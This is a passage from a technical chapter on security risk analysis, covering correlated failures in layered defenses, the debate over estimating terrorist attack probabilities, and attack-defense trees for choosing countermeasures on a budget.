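It is tempting to suspect that the students had talked to one another after all, or had learned the same bad habits. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show that shared failures do not need either explanation. They imagine a large population of programmers and let θ(x) be the proportion whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers from this population work with no contact at all, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs, the chance that both fail is

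(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than the product of their average failure rates implies, even if the programmers work completely separately.

Their analogy is a pair of coins tossed under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26 instead of 0.5² = 0.25. The coins don't affect each other, but one tail is evidence that the condition favors tails, just as one scanner's miss is evidence that the attachment is of a difficult type.

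Assuming that failures are independent can cause a large error when failures are rare and concentrated on a few hard inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, which uses made-up rates, a program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and the designers want a voting system that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions of the program would be enough if failures were independent, but under their model the designers need 17.

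Their model assumes that all the programmers work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend it to versions built by deliberately different methods, so that an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. A covariance then replaces the variance, and if it is negative, the versions can in theory do better than independent ones. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anybody could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. The covariance was positive in the data from the 1986 experiment, and the one negative case they cite comes from an experiment they call rather contrived.

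### When one layer covers for the other

A designer of security layers may be better placed to get a negative covariance, because the weaknesses of a scanner are often known in advance. Suppose the company replaces its second scanner with a system that gives plain files a quick check and holds nearly every archive for a person to inspect. It misses 5.8% of malicious plain files, 0.9% of malicious archives and 0.1% of password-protected ones. Its average miss rate is 5.3%, the same as that of the scanner it replaces, but the pair behaves quite differently:

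| Second layer | Average miss rate | Product of the averages | Average of the products | Largest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scanner | 5.3% | 0.24% | 1.3% | 72% |
| Inspection of archives | 5.3% | 0.24% | 0.12% | 0.18% |
| Inspection, but staff release 5% of malicious password-protected archives | 5.4% | 0.24% | 0.17% | 4.5% |

Against the inspection system, an attacker's best choice is an ordinary archive, which succeeds 0.2 × 0.009 = 0.18% of the time. That is lower than the product of the layers' average failure rates, because each layer is strong where the other is weak. Usually, an attacker who can choose the path succeeds more often than that product suggests.

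The exception needs a negative covariance, because the largest product can never be smaller than the average of the products. But a negative covariance does not guarantee it. In the last row, staff sometimes release password-protected archives because the sender phones to ask for them. Random malicious mail still gets through less often than independence implies, so a test on a representative sample would not reveal a problem. But an attacker who chooses the path gets through 4.5% of the time, almost 20 times the product of the averages. So the exception holds only if at least one layer is strong on every path, including the rare paths on which the company has the least data.

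*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies the software models to this kind of problem, using the example of two intrusion detection systems that watch a network for attacks. It recommends "tailored diversity", which means making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. It also warns against simply buying the two detectors with the best average scores, since two individually weaker products can catch more together if they miss different attacks.

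To choose well, a buyer needs each product's miss rate by type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini found that the few published tests of intrusion detectors often gave only averages. With rates by type, the buyer can calculate an upper limit on the joint miss rate without testing the products together, because they can't both miss a type more often than the better product for that type does alone. For the original e-mail scanners, those limits are 2%, 20% and 80%, which average 4.4% over the usual mix of mail. If an attacker chooses the type, the limit is 80%.

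Their formula weights each attack by how often it occurs, so it gives the average of the products. They point out that attackers control the mix of attacks, which is why the largest product matters too. Even that figure can be too low if the attack types are broad. Suppose the archives in the first table include one obscure format that neither scanner can read. The table still shows 6% for archives, but an attacker who uses that format gets through every time. Narrower types help, but a defender can only list types that somebody has thought of.

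### More than one try

So far the attacker has had one attempt and has known which path to take. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs much less knowledge. Somebody who sends the company one attachment of each type, with no idea which works best, gets at least one past the original two scanners with probability

1 − 0.9996 × 0.94 × 0.28 = 0.74.

That is slightly better than the 72% chance of success for an expert with only one attempt. More generally, if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 pieces of malicious mail in the usual mix, the chance that at least one gets through is 73% using the average of the products, but 21% using the product of the averages.

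Repeated attempts are not always independent. Sending the same file to the same scanner twice usually gives the same result, so the attacker has to change something each time. A defender who blocks a sender after the first failure also limits the number of attempts, n. But an attacker who succeeds can repeat the attack until the defender finds and closes the hole, and Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively.

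### The lock that confirms each dial

Repeated attempts are far more effective if the attacker can tell which layer stopped each one. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, and a thief who learns nothing until the lock opens may have to try them all. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can find the digits one dial at a time, which takes at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 attempts. With ten attempts, the thief has a 1% chance of opening the silent lock and a 12% chance of opening the clicking one.

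The clicking lock still has three dials, and each is as hard to guess as before. But the attacker can now solve them one at a time, so the attempts add up instead of multiplying. For m layers that each take up to n attempts, the maximum total falls from nᵐ to m × n.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same pattern for the 13 root servers of the Internet's address system, which is meant to keep working as long as one server survives. Fires and hardware faults at different sites are nearly independent, so the chance that accidents disable all 13 is negligible. But an attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server needs only about 13 times the effort of guessing one. If all the servers share a back door, attacking 13 takes hardly more effort than attacking one.

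Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, calculate a saboteur's odds against an electric motor whose controller receives sensor readings over three encrypted channels. The controller follows the majority, so the saboteur has to forge messages on two channels and needs two keys. Gashi and colleagues assume that a flaw has made the number of possible keys small enough to search. Each message contains a checksum that comes out right only with the correct key, so the saboteur can confirm one key before starting on the next. Finding two keys for certain therefore takes only twice as many attempts as finding one.

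The second key adds more protection against a saboteur who cannot make enough attempts for a complete search. With enough attempts to try a tenth of the possible keys, the saboteur finds one key with probability 0.1 but two keys with probability of about 0.1²/2 = 0.005. A 20% chance of success takes about three times as many attempts against two keys as against one, and a 2% chance takes ten times as many. With feedback, the attempts needed to search for each key add instead of multiplying, but the chance of success within a few attempts still shrinks roughly as a product does.

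In this case the formula for accidents overstates the danger. If each of the three channels failed by accident with probability 0.1, independently, the chance of losing at least two would be 0.028, more than five times the saboteur's 0.005 chance of success. Gashi and colleagues explain that accidents can affect all the channels at once, whereas effort a saboteur puts into one channel is not available for another.

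Defenders can try to withhold feedback, for instance by sending the same error message whichever layer blocked an attempt. This does not work if attackers can get the layers themselves. A sender who buys copies of both e-mail scanners can test files against each at home, and the company never sees the failures. Gashi and colleagues likewise expect that some attackers could buy the motor's control system and study it in their own laboratory.

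Adding up the attempts needed for each layer also works only if the attacker can keep a solution to one layer while working on the next. Suppose 1 in 100 ways of altering a malicious file gets it past the first scanner, and 1 in 100 gets it past the second. If the sender can combine the two alterations, finding them takes about 200 attempts on average. But if the second alteration undoes the first, the sender has to find a single version that gets past both scanners, which takes about 10,000 attempts on average if the scanners' misses are independent.

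## Should a model estimate how often attacks happen, or assume that one is attempted?

Every calculation about the e-mail scanners began with an attachment that somebody had already sent. A company deciding how much to spend on scanners may also want to know how often people send one. The usual way to include this is to multiply three numbers:

risk = probability of attack × probability of success, given an attack × consequence.

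Suppose a warehouse has a 10% chance of an attempted burglary this year, half of all attempts would succeed, and a successful burglary costs $200,000. The risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $10,000 a year. Security analysts call these three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. A lock that halves the burglars' chance of success also halves the risk, so it is worth up to $5,000 a year.

The formula is sound as probability theory, since its first two factors follow the general rule for an AND gate. Analysts disagree about the probability of attack. Some think experts can estimate it well enough to guide spending, while others think nobody can, or that the estimate becomes wrong as soon as defenders act on it. Engineers who protect nuclear sites usually avoid the problem by setting this probability to one.

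### Assuming an attack

Engineers protecting a nuclear site start from a design basis threat, a description of the attackers the site must be able to defeat: how many there are, what weapons and tools they carry, and what they are willing to do. They then assess whether that group would succeed if it attacked. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* defines effectiveness as the probability that guards interrupt the attackers, multiplied by the probability that the guards then defeat them.

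*Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2022) shows how the layers enter the calculation. If the sensors along the attackers' route detect them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the chance of interrupting them is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.94. If the guards then win 90% of the time, effectiveness is 0.94 × 0.9 ≈ 0.85, and the attack succeeds about 15% of the time. This calculation treats the sensors as independent. The paper lists that assumption among the simplifications that make the method conservative, which is odd, since weaknesses shared by the sensors would make the result too optimistic.

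The approach is applied to a made-up plant where saboteurs cut off the power supply and disable the backup generators and pumps. Portable emergency equipment can still prevent core damage, and in one of the four attack scenarios it lowers the probability of damage from 0.33 to 0.04. The plant could also remove four guard posts without raising the attackers' chance of success above its original level.

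An attack frequency that is the same before and after a change would not affect which design is better in comparisons like these, because it multiplies both results by the same number. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* makes a similar argument for water utilities, that a risk model built on historical frequency or available intelligence does not show how a facility would fare in an attack nobody expected.

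### The case for an estimate

The best-known attempt to estimate the probability of attack is the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A 2004 presidential directive ordered regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons, the first due by January 2006. DHS (2008) describes the method as a direct extension of risk assessment for nuclear power plants. It uses event trees, which trace events forward from a starting point, instead of fault trees. The tree starts with how often a terrorist group initiates an attack, then branches by group, target and biological agent (28 in all). Experts supplied the probabilities of the terrorists' choices.

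Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defend this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Steven Bennett managed the assessment. They regard a probability as a degree of belief, so an analyst can always state one, however little data there is. They admit that absolute figures are very hard to get, but think experts can more easily make relative judgments. An expert who cannot say how likely a nuclear attack is in the next ten years may still be able to judge whether a "dirty bomb" made with hospital material is more likely than an improvised nuclear device.

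They also argue that governments already act on such estimates but express them in words. In 1951, US intelligence called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". State Department officials took this to mean odds well below the 65% that Sherman Kent, one of the intelligence officials responsible, had in mind. When Kent polled his co-authors, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. Stating a number would have exposed the disagreement, although it would not have settled who was right.

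Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt to defenses. They propose estimating baseline probabilities of attack from current defenses and terrorist aims, then estimating them again when the defenses change. Equipping airliners with countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles, for example, should make terrorists less likely to try such missiles. Ezell and colleagues see "no fundamental difference" between this and estimating the probability of an earthquake or an engine failure from current knowledge. But they concede that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defense and changed their plans, so they recommend showing decision makers both the baseline and the revised estimates.

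### Should the probability be an input or an output?

The objection to estimating how often attacks happen is almost as old as probabilistic risk assessment. In 1976, Norman Rasmussen, the MIT professor who led the Reactor Safety Study, said he did not believe the study's procedures could quantify the risk of deliberate attacks, because attacks lack the randomness that the statistics require.

In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the National Research Council, which advises the US government, reached a similar conclusion about the bioterrorism model, writing that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". If experts supply the probability that terrorists choose a particular agent, that figure stays the same after the government stockpiles a vaccine, until somebody asks the experts again. If the model instead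 calculates the terrorists' best option from their goals, resources and knowledge of the defenses, the vaccine changes the answer automatically. The model of the thief who stays at home when no attack is profitable works this way.

The committee also recommended deleting two stages of the model. It called the stage for how often groups initiate attacks a distracting embellishment. It objected to the stage for repeated attacks because it thought every assumption in the model would change after the first attack, so the earlier analysis would no longer apply. It also found mathematical errors, and advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The committee still supported using experts, but objected to relying exclusively on their estimates of terrorist decisions.

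DHS (2008) disputed nearly all of this in a technical review. It said that intelligence analysts had already considered the terrorists' objectives when they gave their probabilities, and that all but one of the alleged errors were misunderstandings. It also criticized the committee's alternatives for assuming that terrorists know which choices cause the most harm, when the US government could not always predict the consequences of an attack after a decade of work on models. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists believe an attack would achieve, which DHS did not have. This is a fair criticism of models that assume the worst, although experts who estimate the terrorists' choices directly have to guess those beliefs too.

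The review also reported that a simpler analysis by DHS confirmed 75% to 80% of the assessment's priorities. Agreement between two in-house analyses is weak evidence that either matches what terrorists would do. A poll of seven risk experts that Ezell and von Winterfeldt conducted for DHS is also weak evidence. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted other methods alongside them. The experts were not necessarily familiar with the bioterrorism assessment, and Ezell and von Winterfeldt had already written a note in favor of the method.

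### When attackers respond to the estimate

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized the formula itself in a 2008 article. He argued, among other things, that threat, vulnerability and consequence are often correlated, so using the formula with separate estimates of each can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a company has two depots with equally valuable stock, and each has a 0.2 chance of an attempted burglary this year. The first depot has no guard on half of all nights, and burglary always works on those nights and never on the others. Its average chance of success is therefore 0.5, and multiplying this by the chance of an attempt gives a risk of 0.1. The second depot has a 0.6 chance of success every night, which gives a risk of 0.12. But burglars who watch the first depot come only when the guard is away, and then they always succeed, so its true risk is 0.2, higher than the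 second depot's.

Gerald Brown, who had been a member of the National Research Council committee, then joined Cox to dispute the claim that there is no fundamental difference between estimating terrorism and estimating accidents. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) give two examples in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely and the attacker knows the results. In the first, the attacker avoids the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably would not work. That leaves the middle one, so the attacks ranked most likely have a probability of zero. In the second, the attacker has no idea which attack would work and attempts whichever one the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. The attacker would follow any ranking, so a randomly generated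 one would be just as accurate.

The two attackers could face identical rankings, so an analyst would need to know which rule the attacker follows to predict the attack. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can also read a risk estimate and respond to it. The results could be kept secret, but Brown and Cox argue that an estimate can mislead even if nobody outside the government sees it.

### Two cities and one budget

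Their example has two possible targets, A and B, which could be port cities. Everybody initially agrees that an attack would succeed with probability 0.3 on A and 0.6 on B. The attacker can carry out only one attack and wants only to succeed. A successful attack kills a million people without extra protection. With the available budget, the defender can cut that to 100,000 in one city or to 200,000 in each.

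The conventional analysis predicts an attack on B, the likelier to succeed, and recommends spending everything there. But suppose the attacker can do some research beforehand and find out for certain whether an attack on B would work. With a probability of 0.6 it would, and the attacker goes ahead. With a probability of 0.4 it would not, and the attacker tries A instead, where the chance of success is still 0.3. The expected number of lives saved is then

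- defending only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- splitting the budget: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

So the right defense depends on what the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox calculate the attack probabilities for three cases but the lives saved for only this one. The other figures in the table follow from their assumptions.

| What the attacker can learn first | Attack on A | Attack on B | Lives saved by defending only B | Lives saved by splitting |
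|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change the choice | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each would work (choosing A if both would) | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

A defender who does not know which row applies can't calculate a single correct probability of attack. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the option whose worst result over all the possible probabilities is least bad. Here that option is splitting the budget, which leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths in any of the three cases, while defending only B could lead to 342,000. Assuming an attack on each city in turn leads to the same choice. With only B defended, an attack on A would cause 300,000 expected deaths. With the budget split, the worse case is an attack on B, which would cause 120,000. However, if the attacker can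 learn nothing useful, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending only B.

Brown and Cox also seem wrong to say that the defender's risk is lowest in the last row because a well-informed attacker sometimes sees that neither attack would work and gives up. The probability of an attempt does fall, from 100% to 72%. But all of those attempts succeed, whereas an uninformed attack on B succeeds only 60% of the time, so the probability of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

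### The exchange of letters

Ezell and Collins answered in a letter to the same journal. Brown and Cox (2011) quote its main points in their response, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot take into account knowledge they don't have, and that attackers often know things that analysts don't.

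Ezell also objected that nobody had shown that methods based on toy examples would scale up to real terrorism risk analysis. Brown and Cox answer that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is logically correct, and it refutes the idea that estimating terrorism never differs from estimating accidents. But it doesn't show how often the formula is wrong in practice, and Ezell and colleagues had claimed only that expected consequences are a useful first-order indicator of risk.

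Brown and Cox had cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasts as evidence that expert judgments about such events do slightly worse than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military program that aims to predict political crises with 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of that program, which found that simple models could come close to the target largely by carrying past values forward. Such a model misses every conflict that is about to start or stop, which are the events people want forecast. Brown and Cox add that nobody has ever shown the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula to do better than chance, and the passages they quote from the letter include no test against actual attacks that would answer this.

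### What an assumed attack leaves out

Deterrence is the most obvious thing left out when we assume an attack. Suppose ten groups a year try to break into a depot and three succeed. The owner builds a high fence, and nine groups stay away. The tenth is the most capable and succeeds half the time. Successful break-ins fall from three a year to one every two years, even though the success rate rises from 30% to 50%. An engineer who tests the fence against a design basis threat does not count the benefit of deterring the other nine groups.

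The same problem arises when officials want to save money on protection because attacks are rare. *Frequency of attack and the safeguards and security risk evaluation process* responds to proposals to lower the attack frequency in the risk equation of the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons sites. It argues that attacks on US nuclear facilities are rare because protection deters them. If so, cutting protection because attacks are rare could make them more common. But the paper assumes that deterrence is the cause without proving it, and attacks would be just as rare if hardly anyone wanted to make them.

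A model that assumes an attack on one site also omits attacks that better protection diverts to another site, and it does not help a government choose between threats. A raid by twenty armed men might be far more likely to succeed than theft by an employee, but that does not justify spending more on stopping raids if employees steal every month and raids never happen. In practice, the design basis threat fixes this choice in advance. Attackers who fit its description get a probability of one and all others in effect get zero, so the analysis still contains an implicit estimate of likelihood.

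Nor does assuming an attempt settle the chance that it succeeds, because that depends on when the attacker chooses to act. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who watches a target whose weakness varies from day to day and strikes only when the chance of success is above some threshold. Suppose the chance varies evenly between 0 and 100%:

| Attacker's threshold | Average wait | Share of attacks that succeed |
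|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 50% |
| 50% | 2 days | 75% |
| 90% | 10 days | 95% |
| 99% | 100 days | 99.5% |

The target is equally well protected in every row, and only the attacker's patience differs. An analyst who assumes an attack on an average day would report a 50% chance of success, which is far too low for an attacker who needs to succeed only once and can wait three months. Thieves who come back repeatedly have fewer successes overall if they wait. Over 100 days, a thief who strikes every day succeeds about 50 times, and the most patient one about once.

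It matters just as much who attacks. Brown and Cox give invented records of two types of attack by two groups:

| Attackers | Type A succeeded | Type B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the last row would strengthen the defenses against type A, which seems four times as likely to succeed. But type B works better for both groups, and it looks weak only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. If the new defenses push all attackers toward type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles, and about half of all attacks would succeed, up from 29%.

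The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) advises against using probabilistic risk assessment to design security at the US nuclear weapons sites, mainly because there is no comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies an attacker might use or their probabilities of success. That doubt also applies to the nuclear engineers' method, even though that method leaves out attack frequency. The committee still saw value in structured analysis of weaknesses. It wanted sites to consider a wider range of attackers, track what information an adversary could obtain, and have an overall strategy for deterrence.

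### Counting burglaries and rare attacks

Attack frequencies are usable when many unconnected people make many attacks. In a city with 100,000 homes and 1,000 burglaries a year, a sensible forecast for next year is an average risk of 1% per home, because no single burglar decides the total and few burglars would see the forecast and react to it. A household that installs an alarm or leaves its door open has a different risk from the average. The company with the e-mail scanners can also use frequencies, since its logs may contain hundreds of malicious attachments a week, although they leave out any that nobody recognized.

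With less data, a rough rating may be the most that analysts can justify. *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures*, by Biringer and Danneels, adapts the nuclear method to civilian sites and puts the likelihood of attack back into the equation. Analysts rate that likelihood on a scale that starts at very low. They use police and intelligence records to judge whether a hostile group exists nearby, whether it has the means to attack, whether it has shown intent or committed such acts before, and whether it is preparing to attack this particular site. Biringer and Danneels intend the ratings mainly for ranking threats. Insurance modelers also use relative probabilities for terrorism.

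The historical record is a poor guide to how often capable opponents attempt rare attacks. If nobody has attempted a certain kind of attack in 50 years, the true rate could plausibly be anything from nearly zero to about 6% a year. If a successful attack would cost $1 billion and half of attempts would succeed, the expected loss is between nearly nothing and $30 million a year. That range is too wide to help decide whether to buy an upgrade that costs $10 million a year. The calculation also assumes that the next 50 years will be like the last, and a single new group of attackers could make that assumption false.

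In *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, Wyss (2022) of Sandia National Laboratories, which develops security methods for US nuclear sites, describes a dilemma in estimating the probability of attack. A single figure misleads decision makers, but the full uncertainty gives them nothing they can act on. The probability also combines many guesses: that a hostile group will exist, want this outcome, find a weakness, get the tools, accept the risks, and prefer this target to all others. Any of these conditions can change overnight, whereas a new perimeter has to last for decades.

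Wyss therefore proposes ranking attacks by how difficult they are and how much harm they would do, and fixing the easy and harmful ones first. Difficulty is a property of the target that the defender can change, and it shifts more slowly than attackers' intentions. Estimating it does not require guessing who might attack, although the defender still has to decide which attackers to deter. Wyss keeps the probability of attack for short-term decisions. When intelligence suggests that a group is preparing to attack a particular site this month, even a rough estimate helps decide where to send extra guards.

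## How do attack-defense trees include the defender's choices?

A defender can use Wyss's ranking to decide which easy and harmful attacks to address first, but every fix changes what an attacker will do next. An attack-defense tree is an attack tree that also includes the defender's countermeasures and the attacker's responses to them, so an analyst can work out which attack will be cheapest after a particular defense is added. Analysts have drawn such trees for cash machines, electricity meters and systems built on language models.

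### Countermeasures and counterattacks

*Attack–defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2014) describes trees in which the attacker and the defender each have their own kind of node. Both break their goals down with AND and OR gates. Any node may have one child of the opposite kind, a countermeasure, which may have a countermeasure of its own. A defender with several countermeasures to one attack puts them under a single OR gate.

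One example is a company that stores other firms' data. Computer systems used to accept any password, so many people chose names or dictionary words, and attackers tried the whole dictionary. Systems then began to require strong passwords. People wrote these on sticky notes or reused them on weaker systems, which gave attackers another way in. Each of these steps appears one level below the previous one in the tree.

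Kordy and Wideł (2017), in *How well can I secure my system?*, use a smaller tree, in which Eve wants the password to Bob's Windows account. They give no costs for Eve's steps, so the hours here are made up:

- Get Bob's password (Eve, OR)
  - Hack the computer (Eve, AND)
    - Get the file of scrambled passwords: 2 hours
      - Countermeasure: encrypt the disk (Bob, OR)
        - Unlock the disk with a second password
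          - Counterattack: watch Bob type it: 4 hours
            - Countermeasure: security training
        - Unlock the disk with a key file
          - Counterattack: steal the disc that holds the key file: 8 hours
    - Unscramble the password with a cracking program: 1 hour
      - Countermeasure: choose a very strong password
  - Guess the password: 40 hours

### What the cheapest attack costs

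To find Eve's cheapest attack, the analyst expresses every node, including Bob's, as a cost to Eve. Her own gates work as in an ordinary attack tree, with the smallest cost at an OR gate and the sum at an AND gate. Bob's gates reverse these rules. If he protects the disk with both a password and a key file, Eve has to defeat both, so their costs add up. If one of his defenses needed two parts to work together, she would only have to defeat the cheaper part. The cost of a step with a countermeasure is the cost of the step plus the cost of defeating the countermeasure, and a defense she cannot defeat has infinite cost.

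Suppose Bob encrypts the disk with a password and does nothing else. Eve's cheapest attack then takes

min(2 + 4 + 1, 40) = 7 hours.

If he also takes the training, she can no longer watch him type, and the result is min(2 + ∞ + 1, 40) = 40 hours.

| Bob's defenses | Eve's cheapest attack | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | Get the file and crack it | 3 |
| Training only | Get the file and crack it | 3 |
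| Encryption with a password | Also watch Bob type | 7 |
| Encryption with a key file | Also steal the key disc | 11 |
| Encryption with both | Watch Bob and steal the disc | 15 |
| Encryption with a password, plus training | Guess the password | 40 |
| Very strong password | Guess the password | 40 |

The training adds 33 hours when Bob also uses encryption but nothing by itself, so an analyst can't evaluate his defenses one at a time. The calculation is quick, and *ADTool* (Kordy, Kordy and colleagues, 2013) describes a free program that does it for trees with a few thousand nodes. As with ordinary attack trees, the calculation can give a wrong answer when a step appears twice.

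Assigning an infinite cost to getting past a defense with no counterattack is a strong assumption. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) analyzes an attack on a server. An insider can carry it out for €300, and a thief can steal the machine for €400. An outsider faces a firewall with no counterattack, so that route has infinite cost and the minimum cost of an attack is €300. The paper also calculates the probability of success, assuming that every action, including the firewall, works 40% of the time. The outsider then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the chance that at least one of the three routes works is 0.62. The firewall is therefore unbeatable in the cost calculation, even though it fails 60% of the time in the probability calculation. An analyst who wants a realistic cost has to add a counterattack, such as finding a hole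 in the firewall, and estimate its cost.

### The tree as a game

An analyst can convert any attack-defense tree into a game in which two players take turns and exactly one wins, and any such game into a tree, without changing who wins. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010) prove this in *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent*.

Converting a tree into a game turns Eve's OR gate into a move in which she picks an option. Games have no direct equivalent of an AND gate, so Eve's AND gate becomes a move by Bob. He picks one of the steps she needs, and she has to show that she can do it. If she can do whichever step he picks, she can do them all. A countermeasure also becomes a move by Bob, who either relies on it or leaves Eve to attempt the original step. Converting a game into a tree turns each choice into an OR gate and the opponent's replies into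 countermeasures.

The proof defines winning exactly, as having some set of actions that succeeds whatever the other player does. It also lets analysts apply methods from game theory to the trees. But it covers only whether an attack succeeds. Kordy and colleagues leave to future work any treatment of costs, hidden information, and outcomes in which both sides gain or both lose. Both might gain if the attacker buys the goal from the defender, for example, and both might lose if the attack fails but still does damage.

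If actions have no costs, neither player has a difficult choice. *Formal modeling and quantitative analysis of security using attack-defense trees* (Wideł, 2019) uses the fact that extra actions by one player can never help the other in these trees. Each player can therefore take every available action, and whoever wins that way wins the game. Eve wins Bob's tree because nothing in it stops her from guessing. Bob's choices start to matter when he wants to make Eve do as much work as possible but cannot afford every defense.

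### Choosing defenses on a budget

In Kordy and Wideł's example, the defender, Bob, has 50 minutes to learn how to protect himself. He needs 20 minutes for encryption with a password, 30 for encryption with a key file, 25 for the training and 60 to understand what makes a password strong enough. Bob chooses his defenses first, and the attacker, Eve, then picks an attack that still works.

Their program lists the possible attacks and, for each, the smallest sets of defenses that stop it. It then uses integer linear programming, an optimization method that here treats each defense as either bought or not bought. The defender can ask it to stop as many attacks as possible, to limit the worst damage, or to make the cheapest remaining attack as expensive as possible. The last of these amounts to

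maximize C, where C ≤ the cost of every attack that still works, and the chosen defenses fit the budget.

Wideł's thesis extends the method to trees with repeated steps. *Exploiting attack–defense trees to find an optimal set of countermeasures* (Fila and Wideł, 2020) addresses the same problem. Fila is the name Kordy later published under.

Eve has four ways to hack the computer, since she can watch Bob, steal the disc, do both or do neither. The program's solution is for Bob to spend 45 minutes on password encryption and training, which stops all four. If the training took 45 minutes by itself, he would not have time for both, and the solution would be the two kinds of encryption, which stop three of the four attacks.

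Eve needs only one attack that works, so stopping three out of four does not give 75% protection. With the hypothetical hours, she would watch Bob, steal the disc and have his password after 15 hours. Against an opponent who can choose, increasing the time needed for the quickest remaining attack is a better goal than increasing the number of attacks stopped.

The method also leaves out any attack that none of the listed defenses can stop, which here means guessing the password. Suppose Bob's password is weak and Eve can guess it in 10 hours. Encryption with a key file takes Bob 30 minutes and makes hacking take 11 hours, so Eve guesses instead. Because the program leaves out guessing, it would still recommend 45 minutes of password encryption and training, and the extra 15 minutes would gain Bob nothing. An analyst can fix this by including unstoppable attacks as an upper limit on C. The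 tree also has a gap, because Kordy and Wideł attach a very strong password only to the cracking step, though it would presumably make guessing harder too.

A similar limit appears in Wideł's main example, in which a thief wants money from a bank account. Without defenses, the attack most likely to succeed uses a fake website to get the victim's login details, and works with probability 0.57. If the bank sends a code by text message for each transfer, the thief must also steal the phone, and the best attack's probability of success falls to 0.114. Adding a strong password and covering the keypad at the cash machine doesn't lower it further, because neither affects that attack.

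Kordy and Wideł assume that every action succeeds. Wideł notes that this is almost never true of defenses, and sketches a version in which each defense has some probability of working. Computing time is another obstacle. In tests on random trees, the program took about 20 minutes on one with 28 nodes and less than ten seconds on one with 80, but had not solved one with 100 after an hour. Even so, the approach was practical enough for Fila and Wideł to apply their tool to people who tamper with their electricity meters, in *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power meters*.

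### Two paths and twenty hours

Suppose a company's network has two paths to its customer records. Path A takes an attacker 10 hours of work and path B takes 30. The company can make one of them take 20 hours longer. In its logs, 90% of past incidents used path B, mostly because automated attacks happened to hit that path.

| Company's choice | Path A | Path B | Cheapest path | Average over past incidents |
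|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 30 | 10 | 28 |
| Strengthen A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Strengthen B | 10 | 50 | 10 | 46 |

If incidents keep using the paths in the same proportions as before, strengthening B is much better, because the average incident then takes 46 hours of work instead of 30. But an attacker who compares the paths still gets in after 10 hours. Only strengthening A increases the hours that attacker needs, even though hardly any past incident used A.

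*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) solves the general problem of dividing a limited budget among several sites. The best policy against random threats is to concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most impact. If an opponent chooses where to attack, the best policy is to spread the money to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites.

Putting all 20 hours into path A may look like concentration, but it only brings A level with B. The difference is clearer with 40 hours to spend:

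| How the company divides 40 hours | Path A | Path B | Cheapest path | Average over past incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on B | 10 | 70 | 10 | 64 |
| 4 on A, 36 on B, in proportion to past incidents | 14 | 66 | 14 | 61 |
| 30 on A, 10 on B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

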